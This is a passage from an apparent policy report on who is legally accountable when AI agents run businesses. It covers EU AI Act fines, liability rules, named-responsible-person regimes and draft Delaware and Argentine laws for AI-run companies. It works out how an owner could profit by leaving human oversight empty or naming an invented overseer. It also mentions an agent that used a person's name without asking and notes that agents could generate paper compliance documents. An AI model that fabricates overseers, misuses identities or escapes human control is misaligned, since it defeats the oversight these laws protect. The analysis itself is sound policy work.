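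If Tidewell's turnover last year was €200,000, 3% of that is €6,000. This is far below €15 million, so €6,000 is the most an authority can fine it for the breach. The table assumes that each company is independent and of ordinary size for its turnover.

| Turnover in the previous year | Which figure applies | Maximum fine under Article 26 |
|---|---|---|
| €200,000 | The lower | €6,000 |
| €2 million | The lower | €60,000 |
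| €100 million | The lower | €3 million |
| €300 million | The higher | €15 million |
| €2 billion | The higher | €60 million |

The rule makes sense for an ordinary small firm. A bakery that uses recruitment software carelessly should not face a €15 million fine, and a fine of 3% of turnover can already wipe out a retailer's profit for the year. The bakery's owner also has a livelihood and a local reputation to protect.

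The calculation is different for a company that hardly needs its owner. Suppose a competent part-time overseer would cost Tidewell €15,000 a year. Even if an authority caught the company and imposed the maximum fine every year, leaving the job empty would save €9,000 a year. If the authority caught it one year in ten, the expected fine would be €600 a year. Authorities must consider the financial benefit from a breach when they set a fine, but they can't exceed the maximum.

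The maximum fine for giving an authority incorrect or misleading information is smaller, at €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, again whichever is lower for a small firm. If Tidewell invented an overseer when the authority asked for a name, that answer could add at most €2,000 to its fines.

New companies benefit even more, because a company in its first year has no turnover from the previous financial year, and 3% of zero is zero. A court might well reject this literal reading, but the text sets no minimum. An owner who replaced her company every year could at least argue that no fine was due, and she could empty the company's bank account before any fine arrived.

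The definitions of company size also favour businesses without workers. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) defines the new "small mid-cap" category as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. The definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise works the same way, with limits of 250 employees, €50 million and €43 million. An AI-run trading company with a turnover of €200 million, hardly any staff and a balance sheet of €30 million would therefore count as medium-sized. Its maximum fine would be €6 million, compared with €15 million for a large company with the same turnover.

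Suppose one person owns 100 shops like Tidewell, each in its own company. If fined separately, each company would pay at most €6,000. EU competition law treats companies under common control as one "undertaking". If authorities apply the same idea here, they could base the fine on the combined turnover of €20 million and impose up to €600,000. But they would first have to find out that the shops had the same owner. Registering the accountable human behind each company would make that much easier.

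Article 99 sets no maximum fine for breaches of the duties on AI literacy (Article 4), impact assessments (Article 27) and the right to an explanation (Article 86). Member states decide these penalties, and the amended article lets them use warnings and other non-monetary measures as well as fines. The AI Office can fine a company for breaching any applicable provision if the Office supervises the system. The consequences of the same breach can therefore depend on who made the agent's model.

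Authorities' one way around the low limits is to charge for their work. EU market surveillance law lets member states authorise them to recover the full cost of dealing with a breach, and a technical examination of an agent could easily cost more than €6,000. But the bill would go to the company, and the AI Act does not let the authority collect it from the owner.

### Who pays for the harm

Fines go to the state, so anyone harmed by an AI-run business has to claim compensation separately. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant showed that a deployer had not used or monitored such a system according to its instructions, the court could have presumed that this failure caused the harmful output, unless the deployer proved otherwise. For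 other AI, the presumption would have applied only if the court found that causal link excessively difficult to prove.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made the deployer's oversight duties relevant in private lawsuits. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

The new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, did become law. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. A breach of Article 14 could therefore help someone win a claim if they were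 hurt because an agent had no working stop function.

The directive applies to manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so a company that merely uses a product is not liable under it. Suppose the software firm instructs Tidewell to have a person approve any change to safety warnings, but the owner switches that check off. The agent then shortens the description of a drain cleaner, leaving out the warning about mixing it with bleach, and a customer injures her lungs. If the agent was reasonably safe with the check switched on, it probably wasn't defective. The customer would have to sue Tidewell under national law and usually prove that the company was at fault and that this caused her injury.

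She might well succeed, because switching off a safety check looks careless. A customer would have a harder time if the owner had never looked at what the agent was doing. The court would have to decide how much supervision a careful shopkeeper owes, and the AI Act sets no standard for an agent that isn't high-risk. National laws also differ, and some make it easier to sue over dangerous activities.

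Tidewell could still be liable as a manufacturer if it built the agent for its own use, or possibly if it substantially modified someone else's. It could also be liable for the goods themselves, for instance as the importer of a faulty kettle. But only human beings can claim under the directive, and it does not help rejected applicants or unpaid suppliers.

Even a customer who wins in court may not receive the full compensation. The directive sets no upper limit on compensation, so a serious injury could cost Tidewell far more than any fine. But the directive doesn't require the company to carry insurance, and shareholders are not normally liable for its debts. If Tidewell has €3,000 in the bank, the injured customer can expect little more than that. Some laws avoid this problem by making managers personally liable.

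### Can companies show who is in charge?

There is little evidence on whether deployers can document their oversight. The most direct is *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, in which Sharma, a consultant, describes assessing about a dozen organisations over a year. Companies asked about oversight tended to produce an organisational chart. Sharma wanted the reviewer's name, the decisions the reviewer could make, the events that should make the reviewer intervene, the person to escalate to, and a record of what happened when the system went wrong.

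The other gaps were just as basic. Companies could name three or four of their AI systems, and then someone from personnel or legal would mention more. They had opinions about whether a system was high-risk but no approved written decision. Their record-keeping policies did not clearly cover the logs of particular AI systems. People often went quiet when asked at what point they would suspend a system and whom they would tell.

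A dozen organisations that sought help from one consultant are not a representative sample, and Sharma runs a business in this field. The organisations may have asked for help because they were less prepared than average, or they may have been better prepared because they were already paying attention. The findings are still plausible, given that the duties had not yet taken effect.

An AI-run business could produce all these documents more easily than the companies in Sharma's sample. Its agent could write a register, an escalation plan and an oversight policy in minutes, and could use someone's name without asking, as Mona did at the Stockholm café. An authority would learn more by calling the named overseer without warning and asking her to stop the agent.

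### Was the delay justified?

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties because they expected delays in standards and in setting up authorities to make compliance too costly to justify the original date. The law firm Cooley explains that companies would have had to show they complied before the benchmarks were finished. A software firm could have spent a year designing an oversight panel and then found that the official standard required something else. Without a functioning authority, customers would also have had nowhere to complain, and companies trying to comply could not have asked it for guidance.

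Critics replied that the delay rewarded governments for missing their own deadline. In a letter published by the digital rights group epicenter.works, 31 organisations complained that "almost no Member State" had met its obligations. They wanted the Commission to make governments comply, and warned that each further delay put people's rights and the Act's credibility at risk. The Commission can take a state to court for failing to appoint an authority, so it had an alternative to postponing the duties. But such cases often take years and would not have produced the missing standards.

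The case for delay is strong for Article 14, because a provider has to build oversight into a product and needs to know what will comply. It is weaker for Article 26(2), because a company doesn't need a European standard to choose a competent person, give her the authority to stop its hiring agent and record her name. Lawmakers could have started that duty in 2026 and postponed the rest. Deployers would have had some difficulty, since the guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft and providers did not yet have to supply instructions for use. But neither problem would have prevented a company from appointing someone to oversee an obviously high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants.

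## Existing laws that make a named person responsible

The AI Act lets a company wait until an authority asks before deciding who its human overseer is. Other laws make companies choose someone beforehand. British banks must tell regulators which executive runs which part of the business, and makers of medical devices in the EU must have a qualified person responsible for compliance. Germany allows driverless vehicles on its roads only if a human can switch them off. The rule that covers the most businesses is the company law requirement that every limited company in Britain or Germany have at least one human director.

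### Senior managers in British finance

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to punish the people who had run the failed banks. Decisions had passed through so many committees that each executive could plausibly blame the others. The Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, makes firms divide up responsibility in advance. Anyone taking on a senior management function, such as chief executive or head of compliance, normally needs a regulator's approval first. They also have a statement of responsibilities listing the parts of the business they are in charge of. The function must involve managing part of the firm, so a person with no say in the business doesn't fit the role.

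If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can act against a senior manager who was responsible for the activity concerned. The regulator must prove that she did not take the steps someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped the plan before it took effect. A senior manager risks an unlimited fine and a ban from the industry. A reckless decision that brings down a bank is also a crime, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

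One case resembles the supervision of an AI agent. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system that was not ready, and many customers could not reach their money. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It held him responsible because he had relied on a supplier's assurances without checking them properly, even though he hadn't built the system. Tidewell's inattentive owner would fail the same test, and she couldn't plead ignorance as she could under the Dutch authority's test for Clearview's directors.

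Such cases are rare. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, said in answer to an information request that it had opened 34 investigations into senior managers by September 2020. By then the regime covered 811 banks, building societies and credit unions, 546 insurers and about 48,000 other firms. Later figures obtained by the law firm HSF Kramer show 12 new cases in 2022, 11 in 2023 and one between January and October 2024.

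Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR* gives an older total of 64 investigations and one sanction. GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* identifies the sanction as the £642,430 fine Barclays' chief executive, Jes Staley, received in 2018 for trying to unmask a whistleblower. That total leaves out Abarca, and regulators have since punished a few others, but the number of managers punished is still tiny for so many firms.

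The small number of punishments could mean that managers behave better or that regulators rarely investigate. In a 2020 PRA survey, a large majority of firms said the regime had improved behaviour, but firms have little reason to tell their regulator otherwise.

The clearest lesson from the first ten years is that the rules can create a lot of paperwork. A companion scheme requires firms to certify every year that certain staff below the senior managers are fit for their jobs. In HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), firms describe thousands of individual assessments, and several call the certificate a formality. The government plans to remove this scheme from statute and leave its replacement to the regulators. It will also move the detailed rules on statements of responsibilities into the regulators' rulebooks, and regulators will be able to let firms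 fill some senior posts by checking the candidate themselves and then notifying the regulator. HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026) reports that the necessary changes have since been included in a wider financial services measure.

Managers whom a firm appoints by notifying the regulator will have the same duties as those who need prior approval, so the reform still makes a named person responsible. A mandate for AI-run businesses might work the same way. The FCA (2026) decides 94.7% of applications within two months, which is quick for a bank but would be very slow for a shop that an agent can set up in a day. Having to approve every accountable human in advance would also overwhelm any authority. It would be more practical for businesses to notify the authority, which could reject an unsuitable person later.

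The regime already covers AI that financial firms use, but it is less clear what counts as a reasonable step when an AI agent makes the decisions. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the FCA to explain, by the end of the year, how much senior managers must do to assure themselves that their firms' AI is safe.

### The compliance person at medical device makers

Article 15 of the EU's Medical Devices Regulation requires every manufacturer to have a person responsible for regulatory compliance. This person must ensure that each device is properly checked before release, that the technical documents are up to date and that the company reports serious incidents. The manufacturer enters the person's name and contact details in the EU's device database. The role requires a relevant degree and a year's experience, or four years' experience without the degree. A micro or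 small company may use someone from outside the company if that person is "permanently and continuously" at its disposal.

The compliance person has less power than her title suggests. The regulation forbids the company to disadvantage her for doing her job properly, a protection the AI Act doesn't give overseers. But the regulation gives her no express right to stop a shipment and sets no personal penalty if she fails. The consequences she faces depend on national law and her contract. There appears to be no EU-wide count of cases against compliance persons, so it is hard to tell whether the role has prevented any harm or mainly improves record-keeping.

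The Commission nevertheless wants to relax the requirement. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* reports that the Commission's evaluation found many of the device rules "overly complex, burdensome, lengthy and costly", though this criticism was of the whole system, not this role specifically. The December 2025 proposal would keep the compliance person but remove the detailed qualifications (Baker McKenzie, 2025). Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* reports that it would also replace the requirement of permanent and continuous availability for micro and small companies. In June 2026, the Council of the EU (2026) reported that Parliament aimed to vote on its position in early 2027.

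The exception for small companies would apply to much of the industry. The European Commission counts more than 38,000 medical technology companies in Europe, around 90% of them small or medium-sized, and most of those employ fewer than 50 people. An AI-run device maker would have hardly any employees, so it would also qualify if it kept within the financial limits. The AI Act's limits on fines favour businesses without workers in the same way.

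### The technical supervisor of a driverless vehicle

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in July 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. Each vehicle needs a technical supervisor, whom the Act defines as the natural person who can deactivate the vehicle while it is operating and approve manoeuvres for it. She may work from a control centre miles away. Someone who cannot deactivate the vehicle is not a technical supervisor, even if her contract gives her that title. The AI Act, by contrast, requires the person overseeing a system to have the "necessary authority" and leaves the company to decide what that means.

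The supervisor doesn't watch the road continuously. Suppose a fallen tree blocks a driverless bus, which can only get round it by crossing a solid white line. The bus stops, proposes the manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data she needs to judge it. She can approve it or leave the bus where it is. The vehicle has to alert her early enough for her to react, and if she deactivates it, it must bring itself to a safe stop. Whenever the vehicle makes a safe stop, she must also contact the passengers.

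This arrangement avoids some of the problems in the oversight experiments, because the supervisor decides the few questions the vehicle refers to her and does not have to spot rare errors among many correct actions. But it works only if the vehicle detects when it needs help. The café agent Mona did not detect that its egg order was a mistake, so a shop's agent would also need fixed rules for when to ask a person, such as before any new lease or any payment above a certain amount.

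German law also separates the supervisor, who can switch the vehicle off, from the keeper, who is financially responsible for accidents. The keeper is usually the company operating the vehicle, and is liable without proof of fault for up to €10 million for deaths and injuries in a single accident, twice the limit for an ordinary car. The keeper must buy liability insurance that also covers the supervisor, so an injured pedestrian's compensation doesn't depend on the supervisor's savings. The supervisor can still face a claim or a prosecution for her own carelessness.

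The rules have had little use so far. The first well-known approval, in 2022, was for a car park at Stuttgart airport where certain Mercedes cars park themselves, and many later projects were tests with a safety driver on board. There is no public record of a court punishing a technical supervisor. The Act doesn't limit how many vehicles each supervisor can oversee, so operators will be tempted to assign them more as the technology improves. A reform in December 2025 opened a trial of remote driving, in which a person in a control centre steers the vehicle, but it did not change the supervisor's role.

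### Human directors

The Companies Act 2006 requires every British company to have at least one director who is a natural person and at least 16 years old. The other directors can be companies. Parliament voted in 2015 to ban most corporate directors, but the government had still not brought the ban into force a decade later. In Germany, the managing director of a GmbH, the ordinary private company, must be a human being with full legal capacity.

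Jain's *Can Indian company law accommodate AI directors?* explains why India has a similar rule. A director must act in good faith and use independent judgment, and some offences require intent. If a company could appoint software as a director, the officer nominally responsible would be incapable of forming that intent. Jain mentions VITAL, a program that a Hong Kong investment fund appointed to its board in 2014. The fund still had human managers, but if VITAL had been the only member of a company's board, there would have been nobody to prosecute.

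A director has more power than any of the other named people, because she manages the whole company and signs for it. British directors must use reasonable care, skill and diligence, and German ones the care of a prudent businessman, or compensate the company for its losses. This liability matters little while Tidewell is solvent, because its director also owns it and won't have it sue her. If the company becomes insolvent, an insolvency official takes over its claims and can sue her. A German managing director must also file for insolvency within three weeks of the company becoming unable to pay its debts, or face up to three years in prison. The filing rule protects unpaid suppliers, whom the AI Act doesn't cover.

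German law also makes shareholders responsible when a company has no managing director. They must file for insolvency if the company becomes insolvent, and people suing the company can serve documents on them. A mandate could copy this by passing the accountable human's duties to the owners whenever nobody holds the post.

After Barings, a London bank, collapsed in 1995, British courts applied the duty of care to executives who had not understood a subordinate's profits. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, had reported excellent results while hiding enormous losses. A court later disqualified three former Barings executives from running companies. The judge held that directors may delegate, but must keep enough knowledge of the business to supervise the people they delegate to. A director who lets an AI agent trade because the figures look good is in much the same position as those executives.

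Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) go further in *Law at the Speed of AI*. They argue that incidents with AI agents are now so well known that this kind of harm is foreseeable, even when nobody could have predicted the particular mistake. They conclude that a responsible director could not authorise an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it. They also believe directors should know about agents that staff use without permission. No court has gone that far, but the argument follows ordinary negligence law, and each new incident strengthens it.

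Of the four laws, company law has by far the longest record of enforcement. In recent years Britain has disqualified about a thousand directors a year, each for two to 15 years. Most cases follow an insolvency, when a ban is too late to help that company's creditors but still protects those of the director's next company.

### Directors in the EU's proposed company form

In March 2026, the European Commission proposed a European company form called EU Inc., also known as the 28th regime because it would exist alongside the 27 national systems. *The 28th Regime Corporate Legal Framework* (European Commission, 2026) would require a board of one or more natural persons, at least one of them resident in the EU. Directors could delegate their powers only to "individuals" who accept a director's legal obligations. That seems to rule out formally delegating those powers to an AI agent, but a director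 could still use an agent as a tool to do all the work.

The proposal has a weakness that matters for AI-run businesses. Shareholders could dismiss a director at any time and give her lawful, binding instructions. She would not be liable to the company for losses caused by following a lawful shareholders' resolution.

Suppose Tidewell becomes an EU Inc. and its owner hires a student in Porto as sole director. The owner then passes a resolution telling the student to leave all purchasing to the agent. If the agent ruins the company, the student has a good defence against the company's claim, although national law might still make him liable to others. The owner would at least be easier to find, because a sole shareholder must put her decisions in writing and the company must keep a register of shareholders' names and addresses.

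The member states' governments settled their position on 23 October, according to the Council of the EU's *EU Inc* (2026). EconoTimes' *EU Council Negotiating Position Omits Proposed Central Register for EU Inc* (2026) reports that they kept online registration within two days for at most €100, but dropped the central EU register. Parliament's committee had not yet decided, and Euronews' *EU Inc* (2026) describes adoption in 2026 as difficult. Cheap registration is good for founders, but it would also make a fined company easier to replace, so checking who its directors and owners are would matter more.

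### The paid stand-in

All of these rules can fail if a company pays someone to hold the title and sign whatever they are given. In company law, this person is called a nominee director. Many nominees are legitimate, such as the person an investor appoints to look after its stake. The problem is nominees who lend their names to companies they know nothing about.

In the 1990s an official review found that residents of Sark, a Channel Island with about 600 people, held an estimated 15,000 directorships. In 2012 the Guardian identified 28 people who had together served as directors of more than 21,500 companies, an average of nearly 770 each. A person working full time for a year could give each of 770 companies about two hours.

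The four roles differ in how easily a company could fill them with such a person.

| Named person | Check before she starts | Can an outsider do the job for a fee? | Limit on appointments |
|---|---|---|---|
| British senior manager | Regulator's approval; for some posts, only the firm's own check in future | Yes, if she really manages part of the firm | No fixed number |
| Device compliance person | Company's own check; outside auditors for riskier devices | Yes, at micro and small companies | No fixed number |
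| German technical supervisor | Qualifications, as part of the vehicle's operating permit | Yes | No fixed number of vehicles |
| Company director | Mainly identity | Yes | None in Britain or Germany; 25 companies in Ireland and 20 in India, with exceptions |

Identity checks are the cheapest countermeasure. In 2013 a businessman called Kevin Brewer registered a British company with Vince Cable, then the business secretary, as a director, to show that nobody checked. A court later fined Brewer for it. Since 18 November 2025 new directors in Britain have had to verify their identity, and existing ones had a year to do so. India gives each director a number linked to the national identity system, as Jain describes. Such checks would make it much harder for an agent to use someone's name without asking, as Mona did, but they don't reveal whose orders a willing stand-in follows.

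Checks by private firms are less reliable. For *Global Shell Games*, published in 2012, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed about 3,700 firms that set up companies. Of the replies, 48% did not request proper identification and 22% requested none. Rules have tightened since, but if a mandate relied on the people selling stand-ins to check their customers, inspectors would need to test those checks by posing as customers too.

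Limits on appointments end the worst abuses, though a determined owner can hire more people to be named as directors. Ireland also requires a bond, which is more useful. A company without a director living in the European Economic Area must generally post €25,000, which can go towards certain unpaid fines and taxes. That would cover Tidewell's maximum €6,000 fine four times over, even if neither the company nor its director had any money.

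Singapore, where Tidewell moved in the earlier example, requires every company to have a director who lives there, and a whole industry supplies them. Since June 2025, anyone who serves as a nominee director for a living must be appointed through a registered firm, which must judge them fit for the role. Supplying nominees is still legal, but companies must tell the registry which of their directors are nominees and who nominated them.

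Under British disqualification law, a person who knowingly takes instructions from a disqualified director while managing a company can become personally liable for its debts. Courts can also disqualify whoever was giving orders to an unfit director. Under the Companies Act, someone whose instructions the directors usually follow is a shadow director and owes the company a director's duties as far as they can apply.

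### Does liability without control deter anything?

A stand-in who has no control over the company can't prevent its breaches, so punishing her may only make her the moral crumple zone described earlier. The usual reply is that the threat of punishment gives her a reason to demand control or refuse the job. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) writes that when he ran a food supplement company, personal liability made him look for risks that weren't on any checklist and make sure bad news reached him early. He now invests in AI companies, including Anthropic, so he is arguing for a burden on businesses he partly owns. But his experience comes from running the company himself, which a stand-in doesn't do.

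An example with invented figures shows when the reply works. Suppose a stand-in earns €500 a year from each company. Supervising one properly would cost her €2,000 a year in time and cut the yearly chance of a penalty from 1% to 0.2%. Supervision would save her money only if 0.8% of the penalty were more than €2,000, so the penalty would have to exceed €250,000. She probably couldn't pay that much, so raising the penalty to that level wouldn't change what she does. If authorities checked ten times as often, and the chances rose to 10% and 2%, a penalty of just over €25,000 would be enough. She would then have to charge at least €2,000 more or turn the company away, and either would make things harder for an inattentive owner.

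Disqualification works better than fines against people who lend their names to many companies. A stand-in who earns €100,000 a year from 200 companies can expect about two cases annually if each company has a 1% chance of trouble that year. A five-year ban would cost her €500,000 in income, regardless of her savings. A ban would do little to deter a student who lends his name once and never planned to run a company.

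In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a managing director who serves only as a straw man while somebody else runs the company is still criminally responsible for unpaid social security contributions, because the formal appointment gives him the legal power to act. If the real boss stops him from using that power, he can go to court or resign. This is harsh on someone who didn't understand what he was signing, but it is fairer than punishing an employee who never had the power, because a managing director can legally dismiss people, block payments and file for insolvency.

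The same reasoning would apply to an AI-run business only if the accountable human could shut the AI down. A hired director can overrule a human manager by talking to him or to the bank, but she can't overrule an AI agent if only the owner has the passwords. The German definition of the technical supervisor avoids this problem by making the power to intervene part of the role. Under a similar definition, an owner who withheld the passwords would not have appointed an accountable person.

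The law should still reach beyond the named person to the owner, who usually profits from the arrangement and can replace that person. Shadow director rules already target the owner, but an AI agent could make them harder to apply. Suppose Tidewell's hired director signs whatever the agent tells him to. The agent can't be a shadow director because it isn't a person, and the owner could claim that she has never instructed him to do anything. A court might treat the agent's messages as the owner's, because she set it up and gave it its goal. Lawmakers could settle the point in one sentence, by providing that instructions from an AI agent count as instructions from whoever put it in charge.

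## Draft laws and proposals for companies run by AI

A rule that attributes an AI agent's instructions to its owner works only if the agent has an owner. American law may already allow a company that has no owner and in which software makes every decision. In 2026, officials in Delaware and Argentina drafted company laws with AI agents in mind, and researchers proposed rival designs.

### A company that nobody owns

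A Delaware corporation must have human directors, but an American limited liability company (LLC) generally does not have to. Its owners, called members, can decide almost everything about how it works in a private contract called the operating agreement.

In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015), the law professor Shawn Bayern explained how someone could put software in control of an LLC. A founder forms the LLC as its only member, adopts an operating agreement that commits it to doing whatever a particular program decides, and then resigns. The LLC carries on with no members. It can still own money, sign contracts and sue, but the program makes every decision.

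State laws often dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period, such as 90 days. Bayern argued that in some states the operating agreement can override this rule. Critics reply that judges would not interpret a statute written for human owners to allow this. No court appears to have decided the question.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, found Bayern's argument alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he predicted that such companies would do best in crime and terrorism, where having nobody to arrest is the biggest advantage. American states often don't know who controls the companies they register, so they couldn't tell which ones had no human in control. A ban in one state would achieve little, because companies can move their registration and states compete for the fees. *Human Indignity* (2018) reproduces LoPucki's list of reasons for launching such a company. One is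 to limit liability, by transferring the algorithm to a company and giving up control of it at launch.

Tidewell's owner would have little use for this arrangement, since a company without members has nobody to pay its profits to. The arrangement would suit someone who cares more about what the company does than about earning money from it. Tidewell's owner is more likely to want the kind of company Delaware is considering, which an AI agent would run but she would still own.

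### Delaware's draft Artificial Intelligence Company Act

Delaware is the legal home of more than two million companies. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create a new kind of company, the artificial intelligence company (AIC). At first, AICs could exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a temporary programme in which selected applicants test a business under supervision. Each test could last up to 24 months, and the programme would end after 30 months.

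An AIC must have an AI agent as its manager. If it loses its agent, the owner has to run the business and appoint another agent within 30 days. A court can dissolve an AIC that has had no agent for 30 days. The draft reverses the usual company law rule that a company must have a human director.

The AIC must also have exactly one member. It dissolves if it has none, which rules out Bayern's arrangement. One AIC can't be the member of another, but the draft does not expressly stop an AIC from owning an ordinary LLC that owns a second AIC. The committee that admits applicants could refuse such an application.

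The chapter on AICs allows the member to be a human being, but the chapter on the sandbox accepts only "entities" as applicants, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. Because the applicant has to become the AIC's member, every AIC would belong to another company while the programme lasts. That company could be a Delaware LLC. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that a Delaware LLC's founding document doesn't have to disclose its owners. The public register might therefore identify the LLC that owns an AIC but not the people who own the LLC.

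The draft does require some named humans. The owner designates an individual as "member representative" to act on its behalf, and the application must name an individual as the point of contact. Neither is required to supervise the agent or have the power to stop it, and neither is liable for what it does. By accepting the appointment, the representative agrees that people can sue him in Delaware over matters connected with the business. His name goes to the company's registered agent, the firm that receives its legal papers. It can't appear in the AIC's founding certificate, because the draft lists what the certificate contains and forbids anything else.

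The draft is much stricter about the registered agent, which must also serve more than 50 ordinary companies, keep a real office in Delaware, and generally have a manager or director there during business hours. The agent must also follow state rules on checking the identity of its contacts. These requirements would make the letterbox firms described earlier harder to run, but the person in the office only forwards letters.

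The draft has stricter rules than the AI Act on stopping the agent. The applicant must swear that it has "the technical and operational ability" to terminate the agent, and must describe its emergency measures. This applies to every AIC, not only to high-risk uses. The sandbox's administrator can suspend a test immediately and order the company's dissolution, even if the breach has not happened yet. However, the draft requires reports of adverse events but no continuous human oversight, so the owner could meet these rules with an off switch and nobody monitoring the agent.

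The agent must document every action in a signed record, and the owner must keep the business's records for at least two years after the test, compared with the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs. Before dealing with anyone, the AIC must disclose its owner's name and contact details, the planned end of the test and how to complain. The AIC's name must contain "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation.

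The draft also lets an AIC test its business only with a "counterparty", defined as an entity and so not an individual. Under a literal reading, an AIC version of Tidewell could sell kettles to a hotel company but not to a family. This limit would protect consumers better than any disclosure, but lawmakers would learn little from the sandbox about how AI-run shops treat ordinary customers.

An applicant can ask for an exemption from almost any Delaware statute, regulation or licence. The agency in charge of the rule can refuse, and criminal and consumer protection law always apply. Banking is the only business the draft rules out completely. When a reporter for the local news site Spotlight Delaware asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, the principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, said he did not believe a company would do that in the real world.

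### Who would pay for a Delaware company's harm

Zeberkiewicz says the incentive for joining the sandbox is a liability shield like that of any LLC. The owner is not liable for the AIC's debts merely because it is the member. A claimant also can't argue that the AIC was just the owner's agent if the AIC was adequately capitalised when the harm was done.

To be "adequately capitalised", the AIC must be able to pay its debts on time and have enough capital for its type of business. Its total assets must exceed its liabilities, including possible future ones, by a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash. The draft leaves the minimum to Delaware's Secretary of State, so it is not yet known.

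The owner must provide this capital at the start and add more "as necessary" to keep the company adequately capitalised. Creditors can enforce that duty. Read literally, it could remove most of the owner's liability shield. Suppose the minimum is $50,000 and an AIC with $80,000 in cash and no debts sells cleaning products to cafés. Its agent leaves out a safety warning, and an injured kitchen worker wins $400,000. The company now needs assets of more than $450,000, so its owner must add just over $370,000, which is most of the award.

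Under another clause, however, the member is not liable for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" solely because it is the member. A court would have to reconcile the two clauses. The top-up duty may well prevail, because the draft sets it out separately and lets creditors enforce it. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) also describes failure to capitalise the company as an exception to the liability shield. If this reading is right, the draft makes owners pay more readily than ordinary company law does, and much more readily than the AI Act, which sets low maximum fines for small companies.

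But the owner in the sandbox is itself a company. If it has only $1,000 in the bank, the kitchen worker can collect only $1,000, because limited liability normally protects the company's human owners. The applicant must prove that it is adequately capitalised when it applies, but the draft does not clearly require it to remain so, and insurance is optional.

An owner who uses the AIC to commit fraud or wilfully break the law is liable even if the AIC has enough capital. "Wilfully" includes cases where the owner should have known that the law prohibited the conduct. The owner is also liable if she "caused or allowed" business outside the AIC's stated purpose and should have known about it. An inattentive owner would therefore be liable if her kettle shop began trading shares, but might not be if its agent sold kettles dishonestly, because she must have "used" the company to break the law.

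### What the agent knew and intended

Many legal claims depend on what a company knew or intended, which courts normally infer from what its staff knew or intended. Under the Delaware draft, courts would instead presume that the AI agent and the AIC know any fact the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. They would also presume that the agent intended its actions and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person would foresee.

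The draft would be a big change for software trained on much of the internet. The training data for Anthropic's shop agent, for example, probably included the law against its onion contract. Under the draft, a court could presume that the agent knew about the law, although a human shopkeeper could believably claim not to. An injured customer would not have to search the agent's logs for evidence of its motives.

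The presumptions apply to the agent and the AIC but not to the owner, so they make it easier to win a case against the company but not to hold a human liable. A mandate could extend them by presuming that the accountable person knows whatever is in the agent's records, which would leave an owner with nothing to gain by refusing to read them.

Delaware's draft is still some way from becoming law. State representative Cyndie Romer told Spotlight Delaware that the General Assembly would not consider it until 2027. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the draft had cleared a legislative subcommittee by early December. Because it imposes a tax and fees, it needs the votes of three fifths of the members of each house to pass.

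### Argentina's non-human corporations

President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill on 29 May 2026 to replace the companies law of 1972. Milei promoted the bill in the Financial Times as a home for "non-human corporations", though its text still requires some humans.

The bill provides for two kinds of company in which software does the work. The first runs its business through algorithms or AI agents, without employees. It must include the word "Automated" in its name, according to the law firm Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. This appears to be an option for ordinary companies, which would presumably keep the directors their legal form requires.

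The other is a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, which records its ownership and decisions on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. Rules written in code can carry out many of its decisions automatically. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, reports that even a DAO needs a human legal representative for acts that require a person's signature. Human shareholders are optional, but the administrators must be human, and their appointment goes on the public register.

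A DAO also needs a promoter, the person who signs its founding document. Stanciuc reports that the promoter has unlimited liability for the DAO's obligations at formation. The bill releases the promoter from those obligations once the company has properly registered. After that, the DAO uses its own assets to pay for any harm its software causes. The administrators are liable for deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of their powers, or breaches of the law or the company's rules, so an administrator who simply doesn't understand the code may not be liable.

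The authorities can demand information about how the DAO works, but they need a court order to see parts of the code that are protected as trade secrets or by intellectual property law. Those parts may be the most important ones in a company whose decisions come from code.

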